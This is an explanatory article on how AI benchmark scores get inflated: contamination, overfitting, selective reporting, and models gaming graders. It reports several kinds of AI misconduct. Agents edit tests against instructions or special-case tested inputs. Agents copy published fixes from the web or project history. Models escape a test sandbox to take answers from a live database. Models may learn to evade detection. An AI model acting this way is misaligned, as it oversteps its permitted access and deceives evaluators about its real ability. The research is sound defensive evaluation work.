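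Liang and colleagues also showed models the lines just before a repair and asked them to continue. The share of tasks in which a model exactly reproduced at least one changed passage ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. These figures probably include some lucky guesses, because about a third of the Verified repairs change only one or two lines.

In February 2026 OpenAI looked for stronger evidence in newer models by automating the questioning. GPT-5 received each task's description, human fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. A judge model rated how much new detail came out, and another check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI published an example from each of the three models it questioned:

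- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about Django, a toolkit for building websites, and reproduced the exact condition that the fix had added to its login code.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix in an astronomy program had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received little more than a task's identification number. It gave details of the description, the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

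OpenAI did not say what share of the tasks each model could recall. Another of its cases shows how recall can help a model pass a faulty test. A Django task required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this option in about version 4.1, and it then implemented the option. OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could recite a complete fix.

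### Disguising the projects

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of Verified tasks that models recall. Human experts revealed each task to a model piece by piece and noted any correct details the model gave before they had revealed them. Each model tested showed clear recall on more than 65% of the tasks. Much of this was only the name of an affected file or function, but on more than 18% of the tasks the model recalled specific lines of the fix or details of the tests.

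Chen and colleagues then tested whether this familiarity raised scores. They disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering the code, rewriting the passages near the fault and rewording the report. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The disguised program did the same things and had the same fault.

| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
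| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the most leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the report made almost no difference. Renaming also made the agents search much more. In one Django task, an agent produced the same patch both times but took 37 steps with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones.

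The disguise itself might make tasks harder, so the researchers repeated the experiment on the 110 newer tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. Its score was 17.3% both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't add difficulty, but it is not conclusive. A drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only about 4 points, and random variation could hide a drop that small in a set of 110 tasks.

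The drops of 6 to 14 points probably overstate the effect of leaked answers, because renaming everything in Django also keeps a model from using its ordinary knowledge of Django, which would be useful to an employer.

### Planting answers on purpose

Researchers can avoid this problem by leaking a test themselves. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with one value to choose from four options. The correct value was arbitrary, so a model could learn it only from training. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared their scores on the same tasks. Without the answers, the models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Training on the answers raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by almost as much when Singh paraphrased the tasks.

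In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, in the training data of small models. Up to ten copies barely changed the models' scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, and it shrank when they continued training the models on fresh text.

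The two experiments gave different results on rewording, probably because the models had to remember different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a whole written solution, and a change of wording could cause errors. Singh's models only had to remember a link between a task's code name and one value, which a paraphrase doesn't change. Remembering a leaked multiple-choice answer is more like the second task.

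Evaluators cannot use either experiment to correct a commercial model's score. In Singh's experiment, each answer appeared 64 times in training, and the effect varied with the model and the type of task. The largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model has. They found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so ten copies may not be harmless in a leading model.

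Spiesberger and colleagues tried to test contamination at a realistic rate. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples restate an item from a given test. Training at that rate on reworded items from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, raised scores by 10–11 points, even on items that the training data did not restate. But they had found no such duplicates of MuSR in the part of Olmo's data that they searched, so the experiment shows that duplicates could raise MuSR scores but is not evidence that they raised Olmo's.

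### Answers that turn up during the test

An agent that can search the web may find the answers even if its training data contained none. Han and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. On about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. In one case, an agent worked out an answer but dropped it after finding the official one. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak had added about half a point to the overall score.

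Blocking one site doesn't remove every copy of the answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the pages that agents opened while answering medical questions. One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from an Indian medical entrance exam, and got about 95% of these right. It got 84% right on questions where its search results included a suspicious site but it found neither the question nor the answer there. If the two groups were equally hard, finding the answers added about 2.5 points to its overall score on the exam.

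The score inflation of up to 4% that Wang and colleagues report looks too high. It comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 and its score on those where no suspicious site came up. The agent found the actual answer to only three of the questions, which could have raised its score by 2 points at most.

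Google's Gemini Deep Research opened web pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from a US medical licensing test. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Even widespread leaks can raise a score only slightly when the system already answers nearly every question correctly without searching.

### What each defence costs

Keeping the test private prevents most leaks, but a commercial model runs on its maker's servers, so evaluators have to send it the questions. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k problems to commercial models this way. They believed companies don't usually train on such data, but held back a few finished problems in case the others leaked. The ARC Prize Foundation takes the same risk with its semi-private games.

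Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking it. OpenAI and the LessWrong auditor could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because those tasks were public. Zhang and colleagues compromised by committing in advance to publish GSM1k as soon as three unrelated open models reached 95%, or by June 2025 at the latest. This lets others check the test, but only after people have relied on its scores.

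Some designers publish the questions and keep only the answers secret. This stops a model from copying the answer key, but the model can still learn solutions that other people work out and post. Readers can judge whether a question is clear, but they can't check the key for mistakes. This approach doesn't help with a benchmark like SWE-bench, whose answers were public before the benchmark existed.

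Regularly replacing a test's questions lets it stay public and mostly uncontaminated. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do this with recent questions, and Chen and colleagues took their 110 newer tasks from a similar collection. Each batch is uncontaminated only for models that finished training before it appeared, so new questions are always needed. Scores from different months are also hard to compare, because one batch may be harder than the next. Chen and colleagues add that these collections are small and cover a limited range of faults. Disguising old tasks, as they do, takes less work than collecting new ones, but a model may still recognise the underlying problem.

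Evaluators of search agents can replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents that people have checked, as *BrowseComp-Plus* does. This makes results repeatable, but agents no longer have to handle the live web. Evaluators can also ask about very recent events. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that agents solved many questions on an older search test, BrowseComp, in a few steps, apparently by confirming what they remembered. They searched for much longer on LiveBrowseComp, which uses recent facts.

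### Is it only a few points?

Contamination may often explain only a small part of a score. The best models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k as on the original GSM8K, and finding answers online raised agents' scores by between half a point and a few points. Fresh text diluted the planted copies in Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, and companies train on far more of it. Scores have also risen steeply on tests with hidden tasks, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, where leaked answers are an unlikely explanation.

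This is good evidence that models do more than recite, but it is less reassuring for comparisons between leading models, where a few points can change the order. Han and colleagues note that o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose by 6 points between summer 2025 and early 2026. The smallest drop that Chen and colleagues measured when they disguised the projects was at least that large.

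## Overfitting without leaked answers

Overfitting can inflate a score even when no answers have leaked. It means that gains on a test don't carry over to equally hard tasks outside it. This can happen when developers train a model on tasks of the same kind as the test, or when a field reuses one held-out set for years and keeps whatever scores well on it.

### Reusing a hidden test set

Suppose 100 teams each build a system that would solve 75% of all tasks of some kind, and they all test on the same 200 hidden tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the systems' errors are unrelated, the luckiest team will score about 82%. The other teams copy its design, although it is no better than their own. They then try small changes and keep the ones that raise the score, including some that help only on these 200 tasks. After many rounds, the designs fit the quirks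 of the hidden tasks, though nobody has seen them.

A bigger test reduces the effect of luck. With 50,000 tasks, the luckiest of the 100 teams would gain only half a point. Organisers can also limit feedback. Teams submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025 ARC Prize contest, and while it was open they saw their scores on 120 semi-private puzzles. The final ranking used 120 other puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, so any lucky gains from tuning an entry to the first set did not count towards it.

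The best historical evidence on reusing a test comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For most of the 2010s, researchers used the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs to compare programs that name the object in a picture. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

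Overfitting could explain this drop, but so could harder photographs. If reuse of the old set had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most feedback from that set. Instead, the ranking stayed nearly the same, and for each point that models improved on the old photographs, they improved by slightly more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to a bias in how Recht's team had selected the new photographs, leaving about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

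So years of reuse did surprisingly little harm to ImageNet as a way of ranking models, but this is only partly reassuring about language models. Many of their benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so luck can affect the scores far more. And ImageNet researchers mostly trained on the same photographs and competed on model design, while AI companies choose their own training data and can select it to raise their scores on a particular test.

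Unequal preparation of that kind can change a ranking. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared models on a school maths test and a test of general knowledge. Newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing. The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice on tasks like those in the tests, and most of the newer models' advantage disappeared. Much of the apparent progress had been familiarity with the type of question. The study predates most reasoning models, so it doesn't show how much of their progress has the same cause. But in 2026 Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice on reworded questions from a reasoning test raised scores on the test's other questions about as much as on the questions that had been reworded.

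### Practising on puzzles like the test's

The ARC Prize Foundation believes something similar happened with its grid puzzles. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes how a developer could do it. A model writes new puzzles in the test's format and solves them, and a program checks the answers. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process with the improved model. This can produce millions of puzzles without using any of the hidden ones.

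In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and fails on anything else. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a newer form that depends on knowledge. A reasoning model can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from those it knows. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, and the model has practised on enough of that type, every hidden puzzle will be close to one it knows. The model still has to reason, but much less than the designers intended. ARC Prize (2025) acknowledges that reasoning models made this possible "in a way which reflects real progress", since earlier models couldn't adapt that far.

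The foundation's evidence of overfitting is that Gemini 3 used the ARC colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The code pairs digits with colours arbitrarily, so the model must have learned it from ARC material. But the code appears in the public puzzles and in years of online discussion, so the model could have picked it up without deliberate training on the puzzles. The foundation says it can't tell whether the overfitting was intentional or how much it raised scores.

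A system can earn some of the score without practising on other puzzles. CompressARC, a tiny system that *ARC Prize 2025* also describes, starts from random numbers and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 contest, which had practised on generated puzzles, solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2, but it differed from CompressARC in so many other ways that the whole gap can't be attributed to practice.

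*Continual-ARC* (2026) measured the effect of practice more directly. Its puzzles come from generators that build all 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 from 160 basic operations. A version of the language model Qwen trained on some of the puzzles and then tried others it hadn't seen. It was scored on how much its earlier practice saved on later puzzles, and got 0.57 for the kinds it had practised and 0.29 for new kinds, so about half of the benefit carried over.

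Qwen made no measurable gain on the new puzzles when its parameters were kept fixed and it used saved notes and programs instead. In one version, a different model, GLM, wrote the notes with expert guidance and solved 98% of the practice puzzles, but Qwen still couldn't use the notes. Training can evidently raise scores on hidden puzzles even when no answers have leaked. However, the new puzzles used the same 160 operations as the old ones, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with different operations.

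### Changing the surface of a question

Evaluators can look for overfitting by changing details that shouldn't matter. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school maths problems from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of the set with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original, and their scores varied from one version to the next. In another experiment, the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

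Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that much of the variation was consistent with chance. A model that solves 80% of such problems will typically score between 72% and 88% on a set of 100, even if the wording has no effect. They also pointed out that the new versions contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder.

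The kiwi result is harder to dismiss as noise, but it may not show a lack of reasoning. School problems rarely include useless information, so a reader could reasonably assume that the smaller kiwis matter. The results are good evidence that irrelevant details easily threw off the models of 2024, but weaker evidence that the models had memorized the form of the problems.

With grid puzzles, a model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, and in every example the largest shape happens to have the highest colour number. A model given the grid as digits could keep the shape with the highest number and be right each time. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked for such shortcuts by asking models to state their rule as well as draw the answer. They used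 ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around concepts such as "inside" and "above". When given the puzzles as text, some models were as accurate as people, but their stated rules relied on surface features much more often than people's did.

When the models saw pictures instead, their accuracy fell sharply, yet they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone had overrated the models in one format and underrated them in the other. (A stated rule may also differ from whatever process produced the answer, a limit that applies to people too.)

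On ARC-AGI-3, changing how the games were presented raised performance. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of the coloured screen. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games at launch, completed every level of all five. Some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the copies weren't exact, and removing the spatial element may have made them easier. Still, the result suggests that the early scores understated how well models could work out a game's rules.

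An ideal test would use unpublished games and vary their appearance. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) shows how to build one, though its purpose is to test whether models can turn rules they already know into small game-playing programs. It uses 20 unpublished families of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. Each family has ten visual designs, five of which the model never sees beforehand, and colours change roles between designs, so a program that has learned that red means danger will fail. But these games still use ideas familiar to any language model, such as finding a path or matching shapes.

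### Did models learn to learn, or practise similar games?

OpenAI's best score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September with the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% also involved a change of harness. A 55-point increase in two months is still remarkable. GPT-6 Astra could have become better at learning in general, or OpenAI could have trained it on many similar games.

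The foundation calls the second possibility domain-specific overfitting. It covers any system prepared for ARC-AGI-3 games in general rather than for particular public games. A commenter at The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, says that benchmarks are always beaten this way, with large collections of similar tasks, and that this defeats the purpose of testing for novelty. The commenter offers no evidence that it happened here, but it would have been easy. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes PuzzleJAX, a public collection of more than 2,500 puzzle games that run quickly on graphics chips.

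Astra's other results give this explanation some support. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced. It got worse at scientific programming and at reasoning over long texts, though it made fewer false statements and improved at long knowledge tasks. We might expect a much better general learner to have improved more widely. But most tests in such an index supply the instructions and reward existing knowledge, so getting better at exploring unfamiliar games might barely affect the score.

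Results on ARC tests also suggest that skill in one format transfers poorly to the next. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025. Its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 a few months later. However, the games in ARC-AGI-3 are a different and harder task, and the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move.

The hidden games are the best evidence for general learning. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the designers deliberately made them different from the public games, with little overlap in mechanics, because similarity between the sets had been a weakness of the earlier tests. Remembering the public games therefore helps little. Each game is also its own altered-item test, since later levels change the layout and combine mechanics. A shortcut that worked by chance on the first level would probably fail by the fifth. However, none of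 this shows how similar the hidden games are to any games a company may have generated for training.

Earlier models also did better than their official scores suggested. *Schema* (Zeng et al., 2026) notes that models whose training data ended before the games came out scored at most 30% in the basic harness. With the Schema harness, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed all 25 public games, compared with 14 and 15 in their makers' own coding harnesses. If both models belong to that earlier group, as the paper seems to imply, they can't have learned the games from material published after the launch.

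*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) is more cautious about the public games, warning that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games and may have been trained on them. The researchers removed the benchmark's name and the games' code names, but a model could still recognise a game from the screen or how the game responds. They take their near-perfect scores as evidence only that the public set is saturated.

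The open contest entries are easier to inspect because winners have to publish their code. The winning entry scored 72.56% on the fully private games, which the foundation shares with very few partners. Frieder didn't train the model in his entry on the test games, but he trained one version of it on recordings of the agent's play and built the whole system for this contest. Under the foundation's definition, that is domain-specific preparation. These entries show that a modest open model can work out many unfamiliar games when someone has prepared it for that kind of problem.

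*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% with the Provider Adapter. That is almost level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Similar results from three companies suggest a broad advance, but they don't show what caused it. The companies may have built models that learn better, or they may have trained their models on games.

Faisal reports that the contest's organisers say this year's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, drew on the same planning, memory and exploration that the games test. No company could have trained a model on a proof that didn't exist, so this is strong evidence against mere recall. It is weaker evidence of how models perform in unfamiliar domains, because models are trained on enormous amounts of mathematics and can check much of their work.

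There is strong evidence that leading models can learn the rules of a small game while playing it, but it doesn't show how far that ability extends beyond the games they practised on. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls robustness "THE key question" and complains that little is known about how the system works. ARC Prize's own analysis of Astra doesn't discuss its training data. A company could largely settle how far the ability extends by training two copies of a model, one with game-like practice and one without, and comparing them on the hidden games. Short of that, the foundation could report scores on games in a format that no developer had seen before the test. The first ARC-AGI-4 results may offer something like this if the foundation tests models finished before it publishes the format.

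### If practice covers everything that matters

A learner driver who practises only the examiner's route has overfitted to the driving test, but one who has practised on every road in the country has not, even though the test route was among them, because they would drive no worse on any other road. Similarly, a model trained on every kind of task that people care about would be competent. Its benchmark scores would predict its results at work, which is what most users want from benchmarks. Calling this overfitting would penalise developers for preparing their product well.

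Nobody has a complete list of the tasks a model will face. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that preparing a model for each new area costs money, so companies will cover the profitable areas first. Many others would cost too much. New kinds of work also appear after training ends. The report says human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by what a person knows about a domain. That seems overstated, since a good lawyer would be bad at diagnosing patients. But a lawyer could learn a new profession without the millions of practice cases a model might need.

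Broad practice can even hurt performance on tasks unlike those practiced. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) observes that language models bring strong expectations from video games to ARC-AGI-3 about what the objects mean and what counts as progress. A model can finish a game in a few hundred moves if these expectations fit, but if they don't, each further move reinforces the mistake.

Whether practice counts as overfitting therefore depends on what someone uses the score to claim. Practice doesn't undermine the claim that a model can do a listed set of jobs, but it is a serious objection to the claim that the model would learn an unlisted job as quickly as a person, unless varied practice itself teaches a model to learn. *Continual-ARC* offers a little evidence on whether it does. Qwen's savings on new puzzles reached 0.40 with practice from two users and were 0.39 with practice from four,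 so at least for one small model and one kind of puzzle, more practice had stopped improving performance on new puzzles.

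## Benchmark gaming by developers and by models

Benchmark gaming raises a model's score without improving the ability being tested. It differs from practising on puzzles similar to those in the test, which does make a model better at such puzzles. Developers can game a benchmark by choosing which results to publish or which version of a model to submit, and models can game it during the test by satisfying the grader without doing the task.

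### Publishing the best of 20 versions

A company can exploit the kind of luck that lifts the best of 100 equally good contest entries. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 75%. It tests each version on a separate random sample of 200 tasks, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and publishes only the highest score. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The published score will therefore average

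75 + 1.87 × 3 ≈ 80.6%,

which is 5.6 points too high. Even choosing between two versions adds 1.7 points on average. A company can get a similar effect by trying several harnesses or prompts, or by running many benchmarks and leaving out the weak results.

Every score in this example is genuine, but a reader who sees only the winner's score and its usual error bar can't tell that it was the best of 20. The inflation is smaller if all 20 versions take the same 200 tasks, because an easy set raises every score alike. In practice, versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be real. Retesting the winner on new tasks would show how much, because only the part due to quality carries over.

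### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developer could test private variants of a model on the site, see how each did, and publish only the best. The researchers audited the site's treatment of 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, using records of about 2 million votes. They also collected about 5,800 matchups in early 2025 to look for unreleased models under test. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic labs had none.

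The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. In an experiment with Cohere's models, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. With margins that wide, the best of 27 equally good variants would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

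The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of quality among the simulated variants arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Arena's figure is a more believable estimate of the gain from luck alone. The larger simulated gains probably include real differences between variants. Arena thinks it is good for developers to use the site to find their best model, but the variant that wins the most votes may simply have the most appealing style.

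Testing many variants also gives a developer more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not hold with human voters.

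### The Llama 4 entry

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had tuned this version to appeal to voters, and it differed from the standard Maverick that the company had released.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's matchups, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The model fell to fifth place when Arena adjusted for length and formatting. The standard Maverick ranked 32nd, although small differences in score separated many of the models above it. Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

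Meta denied having trained on test sets, but that is a separate accusation from using different models for different benchmarks. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This practice can let a company report a set of scores that no single model achieved. If one version scores 80% on coding and 60% on conversation, and another does the reverse, the company can report 80% for both. LeCun also said he had had almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

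Arena has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that a score from anonymous testing stays "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. A company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the score if they turn out to differ. These rules address the Llama 4 problem and should remove most of the luck from selection. Developers may still test several variants privately, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three.

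### Flaws that models can exploit

Language models can also game a benchmark without help from their developers. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the flaws that make this possible into eight kinds. In some benchmarks, the agent shares an environment with the grader and can change the tests or their results. In others, the agent can access the answers. Some graders accept work that merely contains the right keywords, and a model acting as judge may follow instructions hidden in the work.

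Researchers built BenchJack, an automated auditor that tries to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. The researchers then had BenchJack repeatedly attack and repair four of the better-designed benchmarks, which cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%. Because BenchJack was designed to cheat, its scores show how exploitable the benchmarks were, but not how much of any model's published score came from cheating.

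Designers can catch many of these flaws before release. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, draws on 17 widely used benchmarks and covers tasks, grading and the reporting of results. Its checks include whether the environment still contains material from earlier tasks and whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. It also recommends investigating odd patterns in trial runs, such as an agent solving only the hard tasks, because the agent may have found a shortcut.

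Zhu and colleagues found flaws in other benchmarks besides the airline test that rewarded empty replies. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, without completing any work. KernelBench, a test of writing programs for graphics chips, overstated success by 31 percentage points because its checks missed many errors. Applying the checklist to a cybersecurity benchmark still in development reduced its overestimate by 33 points.

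### Tasks that only cheating can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily models exploit such openings by giving them tasks that no honest agent can pass. The researchers had a language model alter the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions. In a simple example, the agent is asked to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but the function passes the test only if it classifies 7 as not prime. The agent is instructed to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test conflicts with it, so the ideal score is 0%. For the tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers kept an altered test only if both the original human fix and an empty patch failed it.

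GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong expected value, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Agents sometimes edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it, and sometimes wrote code that gave the wrong result only in the tested case.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest. The loosest version told the agent to follow the description and pass every test, which was impossible, so a pass may reflect a choice between conflicting orders more than dishonesty. That explanation doesn't apply to GPT-5's 54% rate on SWE-bench tasks, where the instructions were strict. That rate fell to 9% when Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 a way to end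 the task and ask for human help. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating by all the models, but they also solved fewer of the original tasks.

### Looking up the answer

On published benchmarks, models often cheat by finding an answer that already exists, such as the human fixes for SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own AI models. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed. The model had found the accepted fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the attempts, and had taken it from the project's stored history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

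Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, audited more models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. One language model judged each attempt, and another challenged the verdict. The researchers counted a pass as reward hacking only if the record showed that the agent knowingly chose to use a specific way around the task, and that doing so affected the grade or was meant to. They put other undeserved passes in a separate category, including one in which an agent wrote working tests but put them in the wrong file and the grader failed to notice.

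| Model | SWE-Bench Pro tasks with reward hacking | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

These figures cover only tasks that the compared models passed, and a task counts if even one passing attempt involved reward hacking. The share of individual attempts that involved reward hacking may therefore be lower. The rates also vary greatly by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13% and the Claude models' rates were below 5%.

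The sharp fall in the newest models is encouraging but hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues don't attribute it to better alignment, because the models may not have had the same access to the web and the projects' histories. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection. Nobody has shown that Astra did so. Astra also passed eight fewer tasks than Sol in this comparison, which is consistent with it having stopped copying answers.

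Models sometimes work out that a task comes from a test. In one of Jain's cases, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The installed copy was newer and worked correctly, so the agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug, and it went looking for the fix. Another agent found a web page that contained SWE-bench's hidden tests and the human-written fix.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a far more serious case. Models it was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, broke out of the test environment, and took solutions from Hugging Face's production database. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the models broke out on their own. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test, and it believes they were fixated on solving the benchmark.

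### Sealing the environment

To keep models from looking up the answers, Cursor removed each project's history until scoring time and blocked the internet, except for package downloads. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point. Cursor has a commercial reason to promote its private benchmark over public ones, but its own model had the largest drop in the study, which makes the result more credible.

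Blocking one exploit may leave others open. Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-Bench Pro task by removing the protected material from its history, and a replay of the original exploit failed. But in one of seven new attempts, the agent found another readable copy elsewhere in the environment. They recommend testing each repair with new attempts, which also show whether an honest agent can still solve the task. After they cut off internet access in a robot-modelling task, nine new attempts by three models produced one honest pass.

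A developer may have its own reasons to look for leaks. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a model in training at their company, Poolside, jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to a score of about 64% that would have topped the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and found that the model was retrieving solutions from the projects' histories. After closing that route, the team found further exploits. If it had looked only at the score, it would have kept rewarding the model for cheating.

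### Scoring the cheats

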